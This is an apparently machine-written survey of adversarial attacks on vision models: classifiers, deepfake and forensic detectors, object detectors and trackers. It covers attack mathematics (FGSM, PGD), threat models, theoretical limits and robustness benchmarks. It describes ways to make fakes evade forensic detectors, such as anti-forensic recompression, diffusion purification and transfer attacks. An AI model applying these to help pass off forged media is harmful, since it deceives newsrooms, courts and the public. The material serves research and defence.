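# Adversarial attacks on image classifiers, forensic detectors, object detectors and visual trackers, and what they mean for the security of digital media

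## The four kinds of vision model and how they are attacked

An adversarial attack on a computer vision system is a deliberate change to an image, a video or a filmed scene that makes the system give a wrong output. The changed input is called an *adversarial example*. Often the change is too faint for a person to notice. In other cases it is visible but looks ordinary, like a printed pattern on a shirt. Christian Szegedy and co-workers discovered the effect in image classifiers in 2013, and researchers have since found it in many other vision tasks, including object detection and tracking (Akhtar, Mian and colleagues, *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision*, 2021).

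The effect matters for digital media because platforms, newsrooms and police forces now use neural networks for part of their image work. The four kinds of model that concern them most are image classifiers, forensic detectors, object detectors and trackers. Yongwei Wang's 2021 University of British Columbia thesis, *Adversarial deep learning on digital media security and forensics*, treats image classification, fake-face detection, single-object tracking and image hashing (the conversion of pictures into codes for matching) as parts of one problem of digital media security. Wang devised attacks for each, including one that alters fake faces without visible damage and a physically feasible one on trackers.

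### What each model takes in and puts out

A digital image reaches a model as a grid of pixels, each with three brightness values (red, green and blue) that usually run from 0 to 255. A video is a sequence of such grids.

An *image classifier* takes one image and returns a label from a fixed list, normally with a score for every label. The textbook example of an adversarial attack targets a classifier. Queen Mary University of London's *Visual adversarial attacks and defenses* shows a photograph that a classifier labels "hare". The classifier labels the same photograph "armadillo" after a perturbation so faint that the illustration has to magnify it up to twenty times.

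A *forensic detector* judges where a picture came from rather than what it shows, and in particular whether it came straight from a camera or was edited or generated. *Media Forensics and DeepFakes* (Verdoliva, 2020) describes the traces it can use. Most cameras record only one colour at each point of the sensor and fill in the other two from neighbouring points, which leaves a faint periodic pattern across the whole picture. JPEG compression works in blocks and leaves a grid. The lens and sensor add distortion and noise. Editing tends to disturb these patterns, whether it pastes in an object from another photograph (*splicing*), clones one within the same picture (*copy-move*) or covers one with background (*inpainting*).

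A forensic detector's output depends on its task. A manipulation detector returns a score for whether the picture has been edited. Camera identification returns the camera, or camera model, whose traces best match the picture. A deepfake detector returns the probability that a face is swapped, re-animated or synthetic, and a generated-image detector returns the probability that the whole picture is synthetic. Forgery localisation returns a heat map with a value for every pixel, so an analyst can see the altered region.

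An *object detector* returns a list of entries, each with a box, a class ("person", "car", "face") and a confidence between 0 and 1. The software normally drops entries whose confidence falls below a threshold, so an object can disappear from the output even when nothing in the picture covers it.

A *tracker* follows objects through a video. A single-object tracker receives one target, marked in one frame, and returns a box for it in every later frame. A multi-object tracker takes the boxes that an object detector finds in each frame and links them across frames, so that each person or car keeps one identity number. If it assigns one object's number to another, the error is called an *identity switch*.

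### Where the models sit in the handling of media

Large platforms usually screen content with a classifier before any human review. *A Practical Synthesis of Detecting AI-Generated Textual, Visual, and Audio Content* (2025) describes moderation workflows that combine automated screening with expert review, and newsroom pipelines in which a classifier flags suspicious items for human fact-checkers. This order matters for security because people who review only flagged items can catch the classifier's false alarms but not the items it wrongly let through.

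Newsrooms also use forensic tools to check individual items. *FAccT-Checked* (2026), a review of AI in journalism, lists two deepfake detection tools in newsroom use, TrueMedia and a browser extension from the Medialab of the news agency AFP. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) reports that the extension, now called the Verification Plugin, has more than 140,000 users. It offers forensic analysis, synthetic-image detection, metadata, geolocation and a check of signed provenance records for images, and it provides keyframes, metadata and a deepfake detector for videos. The 72 fact-checkers and other users who answered the developers' survey came mainly from organisations such as AFP, Al Jazeera, dpa, Deutsche Welle and France24.

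A detector's score is only one of the things such people go by. *Deepfakes and Synthetic Media* (2026) describes newsroom verification as a combination of the score with a search for the first post, an analysis of the accounts that spread it, metadata where they survive, and comparison with independent accounts of the event. An attacker who defeats the detector has defeated one check out of several. (Metadata often do not survive: social networks routinely strip them on upload, as Verdoliva notes, and that leaves more of the work to the pixels.)

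Forensic experts use image and motion analysis to verify recordings offered as evidence in court. Police investigators with more footage than they can watch can use an object detector to find the frames that show, for example, a red van, and a tracker to join the sightings into a path. They look only at what the software returns, so anything it misses goes unnoticed. Surveillance footage is also poor material for forensic work. *Attack-Aware Deepfake Detection under Counter-Forensic Manipulations* (Fatima, Khan and Behzad, 2025) includes a separate test set for surveillance footage, with low light and heavy compression.

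### From a face to a verdict

The tools often run in sequence. *Interpretable Deepfake Detection in Videos via Explicit Forensic Features and Temporal Modeling* (Benhama, Allili and Hamadene, 2026) describes a deepfake detector in which every step is visible.

Their system first resamples the video to 25 frames a second. A face detector, RetinaFace, marks the faces in each frame with five numbers apiece: the two coordinates of the box's corner, its width, its height and a confidence. The software cuts out each face and scales it to fit 224 × 224 pixels. Next, a tracker links the faces across frames. It keeps a running estimate of each face's position, shape and size and of how fast these are changing, and predicts the next box from that (the method is a Kalman filter). For every pairing of a new detection $i$ with an existing track $k$ it then computes a cost:

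$$C(i,k) = \lambda_m C_m(i,k) + \lambda_a C_a(i,k), \qquad \lambda_m + \lambda_a = 1$$

Here $C_m$ measures how far the detection lies from the predicted position, and $C_a$ measures how much the face differs in appearance from earlier faces on the track. An assignment algorithm picks the set of pairings with the lowest total cost. The output is a sequence of crops of one person's face, which the system cuts into overlapping windows of 20 frames, or 0.8 seconds. The system computes 68 measurements of colour, texture, geometry and compression for each crop, and a recurrent network classifies the resulting 20 × 68 table.

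Other laboratories use a similar arrangement. *Beyond Spatial Frequency* (2025) pairs RetinaFace with a tracker called SORT and passes 32 cropped frames to its detector. *The MeVer DeepFake Detection Service*, by Baxevanakis, Kordopatis-Zilos and colleagues (2022), including co-authors at AFP and Deutsche Welle, describes a system built for working journalists. Approved users can reach it through the Verification Plugin. The system splits a video into shots, finds the faces, groups them by similarity instead of following them from frame to frame, and averages the scores of five networks for each face. It then averages the face scores within each group and gives the video the highest group score from any shot.

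An error at any stage can make the verdict wrong. If the face detector misses the face, the deepfake detector has nothing to classify, however good it is. Cao and Gong (2021), in *Understanding the Security of Deepfake Detection*, divide such a system into a face extractor and a face classifier, and point out that its security depends on both. Random noise alone was enough to disrupt the extractor they tested. Face detection can also fail without an attacker, as *FakeOut* (2022) shows with a person standing at a distance in a low-quality video. When no face is detected, FakeOut interpolates the facial landmarks from neighbouring frames, while the production system in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026) uses the centre of the frame, which may not contain a face.

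The face detector can also report faces that are not there. According to *Investigating the Impact of Pre-processing and Prediction Aggregation on the DeepFake Detection Task* (2020), these false faces seldom persist through a video, so a filter can remove faces that appear in only a few frames. MeVer includes such a filter. This kind of filtering may also remove real faces that appear only briefly.

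Tracking errors could make a genuine video look fake. If an identity switch falls in the middle of a 20-frame window, the deepfake detector receives a face whose proportions and skin tone change abruptly from one frame to the next, which is one of the signs of forgery that Benhama and colleagues' network learns. In the last step, pooling the scores by taking their maximum biases the result towards false alarms, because one group of faces with a wrongly high score is enough to mark the whole video as suspect, whereas a fake passes only if every group in it scores low.

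### The attacker: goal, knowledge and means

In research on forensic detectors, the attacker usually tries to make a fake pass as real. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (Mamede, Neto and Sequeira, 2026) defines its attacker this way, and Baxevanakis and colleagues tested MeVer against attacks with the same goal. The reverse goal, making a real picture look fake, probably deserves more attention than it gets. Journalists use the term *liar's dividend* for the benefit people gain by dismissing authentic evidence as synthetic, and a detector's false alarm would support such a claim.

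An attacker may want an object detector to miss an object, report one that isn't there or mislabel one. An altered stop sign, for example, can go undetected or be labelled as another object. Attacks on a tracker aim to divert the track, either to any wrong boxes or along a path the attacker chose in advance. Researchers call an attack *targeted* if it aims at one particular wrong output and *untargeted* if any wrong output will do. The two are the same for a forensic detector that answers only real or fake, because each image has only one wrong answer.

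All of these are evasion attacks, which change the model's input but not the model itself. *Poisoning*, or tampering with the training data, is a different threat that requires access at an earlier stage.

Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the model. A *white-box* attacker has the model's architecture and parameters and can compute its gradients. A *black-box* attacker lacks the parameters. *Deepfake detectors are DUMB* (2026), a benchmark study, divides black-box attacks into three types. Score-based attacks query the target many times and use the confidence it returns. Decision-based attacks also query it many times but use only the final label. A *transfer attack* needs no queries because the attacker computes the adversarial example on another model, the *surrogate*, and then uses it on the target.

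The same study calls white-box attacks largely unrealistic, because deployed models rarely expose their internals, and considers large numbers of queries often infeasible. That seems right for a closed service. Baxevanakis and colleagues keep MeVer's code and weights private and admit only trusted partners, partly because their own tests showed how vulnerable it was to a white-box attack. But some detectors are public downloads (Baxevanakis and colleagues compared MeVer with one), and anyone who relies on an unmodified public model gives every attacker white-box access. In intermediate cases, the attacker lacks the target model but knows its architecture or training data, and can choose a surrogate accordingly. Mamede and colleagues score attackers with and without this knowledge separately.

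An attacker's methods depend on what they can change. Someone who posts a forged video controls every pixel of the file, at least until the platform recompresses it, while someone who walks past a surveillance camera controls only clothing, objects and perhaps the lighting. Akhtar and colleagues call these *digital* and *physical* attacks. A digital attacker does not have to use gradients. *Anti-forensics*, also known as counter-forensics, uses ordinary processing to hide the traces of forgery. Fatima and colleagues list typical operations: recompressing with a shifted JPEG grid, resampling slightly, removing noise and adding new grain, smoothing seams, shifting colours slightly and passing the file through a social media app.

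A *threat model* combines these assumptions and sets the limits of any result. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026), for example, assumes attackers who can run the best open generators or pay for commercial ones, and who apply the best known adversarial techniques to the output. It explicitly excludes partly edited pictures, so any robustness it finds applies only to fully synthetic images, and spliced photographs would need a separate test.

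### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let $x$ be an image with its pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, $y$ its correct label and $\theta$ the parameters of the model. During training, a *loss* $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the model's output fits the correct label, and the training procedure changes $\theta$ to make the loss small. The attacker keeps $\theta$ fixed and changes the image to make the loss large. In the form that Mądry, Makelov and colleagues gave it in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), the problem is

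$$\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$$

where $\delta$ is the perturbation and $S$ the set of perturbations that the attacker may use. Most often $S$ contains every $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$, which means that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. This $\varepsilon$ is the *perturbation budget*. Mamede and colleagues use 8/255, about 3 per cent of the brightness range: a pixel value of 120 may end up anywhere from 112 to 128.

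For a deepfake detector the problem can take a more specific form. The detector returns a probability $p(x)$ that the image is fake, and its operator has chosen a threshold $\tau$. Mamede and colleagues define the margin

$$m(x) = \operatorname{logit} p(x) - \operatorname{logit} \tau, \qquad \operatorname{logit} p = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A forensic detector labels $x$ "fake" when $m(x)$ is zero or more and "authentic" when it is negative. The attacker looks for a $\delta$ within the budget that brings $m(x+\delta)$ below zero.

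The quickest way to look is the *fast gradient sign method* (FGSM), from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla_x L$ shows how much a small increase in each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient, raising or lowering every pixel value with a non-zero gradient by the maximum allowed amount, $\varepsilon$, in a single step. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) gives the targeted version, which subtracts this step instead of adding it, to lower the loss for the wrong label $t$ that the attacker wants: $x' = x - \varepsilon \, \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t))$.

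One large step can overshoot, because the gradient describes the loss only close to $x$. *Projected gradient descent* (PGD) takes many small steps and computes the gradient afresh each time:

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_{x+S}\!\left(x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \operatorname{sign}\!\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y)\right)\right)$$

The step size $\alpha$ is smaller than $\varepsilon$. After every step, the projection $\Pi$ returns any pixel value that has left the budget to the nearest permitted value. With a budget of 8/255 and steps of 2/255, a value needs at least four steps to reach the edge of the budget and can change direction on the way. An attacker can also restart PGD from random points inside the budget and keep the best result. None of this guarantees the worst possible perturbation, since the loss has more than one local maximum. Mądry and colleagues found that their runs ended at similar loss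 values, and they conjecture that no other method using gradients alone would do much better. This is unproven, so a model that withstands PGD has passed a hard test but may still be vulnerable to other attacks.

Other attacks change parts of this scheme. To hide an object, the attacker replaces the classifier's loss with one based on the confidence of the object's box. An adversarial patch needs a different $S$, which allows pixels inside one region to take any value and keeps all others unchanged. If the image will be rotated, rescaled or have noise added before it reaches the model, the attacker can maximise the average loss over many random transformations of these kinds, a technique called *expectation over transformation*.

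### Measuring success

How much change a budget allows depends on its norm. The norm $\|\delta\|_\infty$ limits the change to each pixel value separately, while $\|\delta\|_1$ limits the sum of all the changes. Baxevanakis and colleagues ran PGD with the same budget, $\varepsilon = 0.2$, under several norms. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, this allows a change of 51 brightness levels at every pixel under $\|\delta\|_\infty$, but only 51 levels in total across the image under $\|\delta\|_1$. The $\|\delta\|_\infty$ budget is more than six times the common 8/255, and they could see its traces with the naked eye. A norm only approximates what people notice. Queen Mary University of London recommends measuring noticeability directly, for instance by showing viewers the original and altered images side by side.

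The area under the curve (AUC) summarizes a detector's performance across all thresholds. A lower threshold catches more fakes (true positives) but also flags more genuine images (false positives). Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the area beneath it equals the chance that a randomly chosen fake gets a higher score than a randomly chosen genuine image. An AUC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. An attack can push the AUC below 0.5, which means the detector usually scores fakes lower than genuine images. Real users work at one threshold, so they cannot infer from a high AUC how many fakes their detector will miss.

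Attack success rate is closer to what an attacker cares about, but authors compute it in more than one way. Mamede and colleagues count only fakes that the target caught before the attack:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{\text{fakes caught before the attack and missed after it}}{\text{fakes caught before the attack}}$$

Akhtar and colleagues define the related *fooling rate* as the share of all adversarial images on which the model is wrong. For example, a detector might catch 80 of 100 fakes before an attack, then catch only 50 of those 80 afterwards and still miss the other 20. The attack success rate is then 30 out of 80, or 37.5 per cent, and the fooling rate is 50 out of 100, or 50 per cent. The fooling rate is higher because it includes the 20 fakes that the detector missed even before the attack.

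### What each kind of evidence can establish

Theory can explain why small perturbations work and, for some models, prove that they must exist, but it cannot show whether anyone will find them in practice. White-box experiments come closest to testing the worst case. A successful attack proves that the weakness is real, but a failed one proves little because a better attack might succeed. Black-box experiments test whether an attacker can exploit the weakness without knowing the model, and their results depend heavily on how closely the surrogate resembles the target.

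Experiments on recorded footage show how object detectors and trackers respond when an attacker can alter the frames, which a person in front of a camera cannot do. Physical experiments don't require this access, but their results cover only the prints, cameras, distances and lighting tested. Tests of commercial systems include the effects of real products' hidden preprocessing and thresholds, but a vendor's next update can make the results obsolete. Only records of real attacks show directly that people carry them out outside the laboratory. These records are inevitably incomplete because the victim of a successful attack may never learn of it.

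A test of a defence is only as good as the attack it uses. The tests that count use an *adaptive attack*, designed by someone who knew the defence. A *certified defence* goes further and comes with a proof of robustness to perturbations up to a stated size. The rules of courts, platforms and regulators provide a different kind of evidence. They show how much weight a detector's output carries in a decision, and so how much damage a wrong output can do.

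## Theory: why small changes defeat a detector

### Many small changes add up

The fast gradient sign method often succeeds even with a tiny budget. Goodfellow and colleagues explained this with the simplest kind of model, which multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Its score is $w^\top x$, and a positive score means, say, "fake". An attacker who may change each input by at most $\varepsilon$ does the most damage by lowering every input with a positive weight and raising every input with a negative one. The score then falls by

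$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon m n$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs and $m$ the mean absolute weight.

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 inputs. Suppose the mean absolute weight is 0.001. A change of one brightness level in every input ($\varepsilon = 1/255$) shifts the score by 150,528 × 0.001 / 255, or about 0.59. If the score is the logit of a probability, a picture rated 60 per cent likely to be fake drops to 45 per cent. With the common budget of 8/255, the shift is 4.7, and a picture rated 99 per cent likely to be fake drops to 47 per cent.

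Random noise of the same size does almost nothing, because its effects mostly cancel. If all the weights have the same absolute size, randomly chosen signs typically produce a shift of $\varepsilon m \sqrt{n}$, or about 0.0015, nearly 400 times smaller than the adversarial shift. A detector that handles noisy pictures well may therefore still be easy to attack. When Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, an ordinary network misclassified 89.4 per cent of their adversarial examples. Two networks trained on images with random noise added misclassified 86.2 and 90.4 per cent, and a network trained on adversarial examples misclassified 17.9 per cent.

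The shift matters only relative to the size of the score. The textbook *Mathematical theory of deep learning* (2024) shows that, for linear classifiers, changing every input by $2|w^\top x| / \|w\|_1$ reverses the score, so half that change brings it to zero. In the example above, $\|w\|_1$ is about 150, so erasing a score of 3 (95 per cent "fake") takes about five brightness levels. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples $n$, but it quadruples the shift only if the average weight stays the same, so higher resolution does not automatically make a detector more vulnerable.

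Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that their usual components behave almost linearly over wide ranges, because designers chose them to be easy to train. When they steadily changed an image of a digit along the attack direction, the network's scores for the ten classes followed conspicuously straight segments. They also tried a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only near points it has learned but generalises poorly. It misclassified 55.4 per cent of the adversarial examples, but its average confidence in those mistakes was only 1.2 per cent. These results are decent evidence that linearity is a large part of the problem, although they come from small networks and tiny images.

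Forensic detectors have an extra difficulty because they may need to respond to tiny changes that other classifiers can ignore. A classifier that identifies hares, for example, does not need to respond to a change of one brightness level, the smallest an 8-bit image can store. But most of the traces that cameras and editing leave are too subtle to see, as Verdoliva notes, so a detector trained to ignore everything faint would probably miss much of its evidence.

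### A ceiling for every detector

The overlap between real and fake images limits every detector, even a better model to which the linear argument might not apply. If a generator sometimes produces pictures that a camera could equally well have produced, even an ideal detector can't reliably tell whether those pictures are real or fake.

The *total variation distance* measures how far two sources of images differ. Write $R(E)$ and $F(E)$ for the probabilities that a real and a fake image fall in some set $E$. The distance is the largest gap between them for any set:

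$$\mathrm{TV}(R,F) = \sup_E |F(E) - R(E)|$$

The images that a detector labels "fake" form one such set. For that set, $F(E)$ is the true positive rate and $R(E)$ the false positive rate, so

$$\text{TPR} - \text{FPR} \le \mathrm{TV}(R,F)$$

If the distance is 0.3, a newsroom that tolerates a 5 per cent false positive rate can catch at most 35 per cent of fakes. Better training cannot raise that limit, but other evidence can, such as several pictures from the same source or a record of where the file came from.

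This distance can't be determined by inspecting a generator, but a working detector gives a lower limit. If the detector catches 90 per cent of fakes with 5 per cent false positives, the distance for that kind of image is at least 0.85. A large distance guarantees only that a good detector exists, so it does not protect against adversarial examples.

An attacker can shrink the total variation distance between the two sources by processing the image. *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors* (Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues, 2023) studied *diffusion purification*, which adds random noise to an image and then removes it with a generative model. The noise makes the two sources overlap, and no denoiser can undo this, because applying the same processing to both sources never increases the distance between them.

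They applied the idea first to watermarks, the hidden signals that some generators embed so that a detector can recognise their output. The *evasion error* $e_0$ is the share of marked images that the detector misses, and the *spoofing error* $e_1$ the share of unmarked images that it accepts as marked. After purification,

$$e_0 + e_1 \ge 1 - \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\sqrt{\bar\alpha}\; W}{2\sqrt{2(1-\bar\alpha)}}\right)$$

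Here $W$ is the Wasserstein distance, the least average change needed to turn the collection of unmarked images into the collection of marked ones. The number $\bar\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as the attacker adds more noise, and erf is the Gauss error function, which rises from 0 to 1. At $\bar\alpha = 0.5$, the two errors must add up to at least 62 per cent if the distance is 1, but the minimum drops to 5 per cent if the distance is 4.

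For four subtle watermarks, Saberi and colleagues measured average distances between 4.2 and 7.3, which are upper limits on $W$. If $W$ is close to these limits, the formula guarantees little at this noise level. The attack did much better than the formula guarantees. Moderate purification lowered the AUC of these four watermarks and a fifth subtle one to between 0.54 and 0.64. The theorem also counts spoofing errors on unmarked images that have been purified, whereas ordinary photographs have not been.

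The bound is useless for TreeRing, a watermark that changes the picture far more (an average distance of 118). TreeRing kept an AUC of 0.98 under the same purification, but its AUC fell to 0.14 when Saberi and colleagues attacked it through a surrogate with a budget of only 2/255. A watermark can therefore be vulnerable even when the bound rules nothing out.

For deepfake detectors they proved a related limit. Suppose a detector turns each image into an internal representation, and its verdict survives random noise of size $\sigma$ in that representation with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Then

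$$\text{AUC} \le \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\left(\psi - \frac{\psi^2}{2}\right) + \frac{1+2\alpha-2\alpha^2}{2(1-\alpha)}, \qquad \psi = \operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{W}{2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma}\right)$$

where $W$ is now the distance between real and fake images inside the representation, and the noise is Gaussian. With $\alpha$ at 1 per cent, the AUC cannot exceed 0.83 when $W = \sigma$, or 0.97 when $W = 2\sigma$. At $W = 3\sigma$ the formula gives a value above 1 and so excludes nothing. Saberi and colleagues trained detectors on faces from the FaceForensics++ dataset with increasing amounts of internal noise, and the AUC fell as the tolerance for noise rose. That agrees with the theorem, but the limit belongs to one representation. A representation that pushes real and fake images further apart has a higher ceiling.

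### Forensics as a game

In practice, the analyst and the attacker each anticipate the other. *The Source Identification Game* (Barni and Tondi, 2013) models this as a game in which both choose their strategies. The analyst receives a sequence of $n$ symbols, such as pixel values, and decides whether it came from a source $X$, perhaps a particular camera. The attacker takes a sequence from another source, $Y$, and alters it to pass as one from $X$.

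Barni and Tondi (2014), in *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack*, set out the rules. The analyst chooses which sequences to accept, but may reject genuine ones with a probability of at most $2^{-\lambda n}$, a limit that falls as the sequence length $n$ grows. The attacker may change the sequence by at most $L_{max}$ per symbol on average. The pay-off is the probability that the analyst accepts an altered sequence from $Y$, which the attacker tries to raise and the analyst tries to lower.

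Whatever the attacker does, the analyst's best strategy is to compare the histogram of the sequence with the known distribution of $X$, and to accept if the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of mismatch between distributions, is below roughly $\lambda$. The attacker can predict this, and so brings the histogram as close to the distribution of $X$ as the distortion limit allows. If both players are rational, this pair of strategies is the game's only solution.

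On long sequences, the winner depends on the *earth mover distance* between the sources. If each histogram is a pile of earth, this is the least work needed to reshape one pile into the other. If the attacker's $L_{max}$ reaches that distance, the attacker wins, however much data the analyst has. If $L_{max}$ is smaller, the analyst can make the probabilities of both kinds of error fall exponentially toward zero as $n$ grows. Barni and Tondi call this threshold the *security margin*.

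Take two sources of zeros and ones, where $X$ produces 60 per cent ones and $Y$ 50 per cent. The attacker has to turn zeros into ones at a tenth of all positions, so the margin is 0.1. Flipping a random tenth of the symbols gets the attacker nowhere, because $Y$ still produces 50 per cent ones. The gap between aimed and random changes is the same one that appears in the linear model. For two Gaussian sources with squared error as the distortion, the margin is

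$$(\mu_X-\mu_Y)^2 + (\sigma_X-\sigma_Y)^2$$

If two cameras have noise with the same mean but standard deviations of 3 and 5 brightness levels, the margin is 4, which corresponds to a root-mean-square change of two levels that people would hardly see.

Real analysts don't know the exact distribution of a camera's output. Barni and Tondi (2013), in *Binary Hypothesis Testing Game with Training Data*, gave both players only samples from $X$. This helps the attacker at any fixed $\lambda$, but their 2014 paper shows that the security margin stays the same. Barni and Tondi (2018), in *Adversarial source identification game with corrupted training*, let the attacker tamper with the samples, and the outcome then depends on the share of samples corrupted as well as on the distortion. Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2017), in *A Framework of Camera Source Identification Bayesian Game*, found in simulations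 that unequal knowledge between the players can markedly change detection performance.

The most restrictive assumptions are that the analyst looks only at the histogram and that the symbols are independent. In a photograph, neighbouring pixels depend on each other, and the demosaicing pattern and the JPEG grid show up in those dependencies. An analyst who uses them may catch an attacker who has corrected only the histogram, so the real margin could be larger than in the game. But a trained network doesn't play the optimal strategy, so the attacker may need much less distortion to defeat it.

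### Does robustness cost accuracy?

A detector could be trained to resist attacks, but evidence from image classifiers suggests that this training lowers accuracy on ordinary images. *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018) reports that this accuracy fell as the attacks used in training grew stronger, and proposes that the loss may be inevitable. *What Do Adversarially Robust Models Look At?* (2019) cites seven works that report such a loss. It also describes a comparison of 18 ImageNet architectures in which the more accurate models were more vulnerable to attack.

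Suppose a model can use one sturdy cue that gives the right label 90 per cent of the time, and 10,000 faint cues, each equal to 0.03 times the label (+1 or −1) plus independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. The average of the faint cues has the correct sign 99.9 per cent of the time, so ordinary training will favour them. An attacker who can shift every cue by 0.06 can give that average the wrong sign 99.9 per cent of the time. A model that has to withstand this attacker should ignore the faint cues and rely on the sturdy one, accepting 90 per cent accuracy.

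Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, split the error under attack into two parts:

$$\text{robust error} = \text{natural error} + \text{boundary error}$$

The boundary error is the share of images that the model classifies correctly but that lie close enough to its decision boundary for an attacker to push them across. A model with 10 per cent natural error and 25 per cent boundary error fails on 35 per cent of images under attack. The training method TRADES balances the two errors, and it won a 2018 competition with about 2,000 submissions. The sum alone doesn't prove that lowering one error raises the other, because both could be zero.

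*A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (2020) argues that a classifier could be both accurate and robust on common image datasets. In the four datasets it examines, images of different classes lie at least $2r$ apart, where $r$ is much larger than the usual perturbation budget. A classifier that assigns each image to its nearest class would be accurate on such data. It would also be robust, because a perturbation smaller than $r$ leaves an image less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from any other, so the label stays the same.

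This refutes the claim that the images themselves force a trade-off, at least for those datasets. Finding the classifier is harder, because the proof uses distances to the true classes, while a model is trained only on samples. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) attributes the difficulty to learning a robust classifier that also works on new images, for which the amount of training data matters a great deal. The trade-off in current models therefore looks more like a limit of data and training than an unavoidable one.

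The separation argument may not hold for forensic detectors. A hare and an armadillo differ by large amounts in thousands of pixels, but a photograph and a lightly retouched copy can be nearly identical, even though a forensic detector should give them different labels. If real and manipulated images lie closer together than the perturbation budget, the argument fails and some loss of accuracy is unavoidable.

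### Why one attack can fool many models

Faint cues could also explain transfer attacks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes adversarial examples to *non-robust features*, patterns in the data that predict the label well but that a small perturbation can reverse. The researchers found such features throughout standard datasets. Two networks trained separately on similar images will both pick up these patterns because they improve accuracy. An attacker who reverses them to fool a surrogate therefore reverses them for the target too.

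Goodfellow and colleagues proposed a related explanation for transfer, that different networks come to resemble the same linear classifier. They tested it by giving one network's adversarial examples to two simpler models. Where both models erred, a linear one chose the same wrong digit as the original network 84.6 per cent of the time, and a radial basis function network did so 54.3 per cent of the time. They concluded that linearity explains a good part of transfer but not all. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) disputes a sharp division between fragile and robust features. It argues that both rest on the same underlying patterns, and uses this idea to build highly effective targeted transfer attacks.

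If the feature account is correct, attacks on forensic detectors should transfer well between detectors that learned the same trace, such as the fingerprint of one generator, and poorly between a detector that relies on compression and one that relies on sensor noise. Experiments can test this prediction. If it holds, an operator would gain more from combining detectors that use different kinds of evidence than from combining several networks trained on the same data.

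### The size of the effect in trained systems

These arguments cannot be used to calculate how robust a trained detector is. The mean weight of 0.001 was an assumption, and in a deep network the corresponding gradient varies between images. The distances between real and fake images are mostly unknown. Even with full access to the network, computing the exact share of images on which it withstands every permitted perturbation is NP-hard, as *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* notes. No known method can therefore do it efficiently for large networks in general.

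Researchers therefore bound the figure from both sides, using successful attacks to set an upper limit on robustness and certificates, the proofs behind certified defences, to set a lower one. Certificates take little computation for *1-Lipschitz* networks, whose output never changes by more than the input does. If the winning label leads by enough, no perturbation within the budget can overturn it. Certificates are much harder to obtain for most other networks, so most of their robustness figures come from attacks.

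## Experiments on still images with full access to the model

### Ordinary image classifiers as a baseline

Researchers most often measure the robustness of image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32-pixel pictures in ten classes such as cats, ships and trucks. An ordinary network labels 94.78 per cent of the test pictures correctly. An attacker who has the network's parameters and may change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can reduce that to zero. Both figures come from RobustBench, a public leaderboard that has ranked defended classifiers since 2020. It tests them with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, and counts a picture as correct only if all four fail.

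Many early defences barely worked. Four from 2019 and 2020 that are still on the leaderboard classify less than 2 per cent of attacked pictures correctly. Adversarial training has done better. The network of Mądry and colleagues gets 44.04 per cent right, and the best result rose to 65.87 per cent by late 2020 and 73.71 per cent by April 2026. The network with the best result dates from 2024 and was trained with 300 million extra synthetic images. It labels 93.68 per cent of unattacked pictures correctly, so an attacker can still overturn about one in five of its correct answers. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97 per cent for a different type of network, but the leaderboard of April 2026 does not list it.

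Better attacks have already lowered some scores. MeanSparse, a network on the list, scored 75.28 per cent under AutoAttack, which would have been the record, but only 73.10 per cent under a gradient attack that approximates the step AutoAttack could not differentiate. Another defence fell from 71.28 to 64.20 per cent under an attack through a related network.

Robustness is much lower on harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes instead of ten, the highest known accuracy under attack on RobustBench is 42.66 per cent. ImageNet's photographs are larger and closer to what a forensic detector receives. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) found that the leaderboard's 30 defended ImageNet models averaged 46.69 per cent accuracy under attack, with a budget of only 4/255. On unattacked photographs they averaged 73.12 per cent, which is 8.5 percentage points below the same architectures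 with ordinary training.

After more than a decade of work on a public benchmark, an attacker with full access to the model and barely visible changes still succeeds on a quarter of small images, and on more than half of larger ones for an average defended model. The forensic detectors in the following experiments had no defence of this kind.

### Hiding traces before neural networks

Forgers could hide traces of their editing long before anyone attacked a neural network. Enlarging a photograph, for example, involves computing new pixels as weighted averages of old ones, which makes neighbouring pixels depend on each other in a repeating pattern. Small random shifts in the sampling positions break up this pattern. JPEG compression rounds the coefficients that describe each 8 × 8 block to multiples of a fixed step, which leaves gaps in a histogram of the coefficients, and forgers can fill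 these gaps by adding suitable noise.

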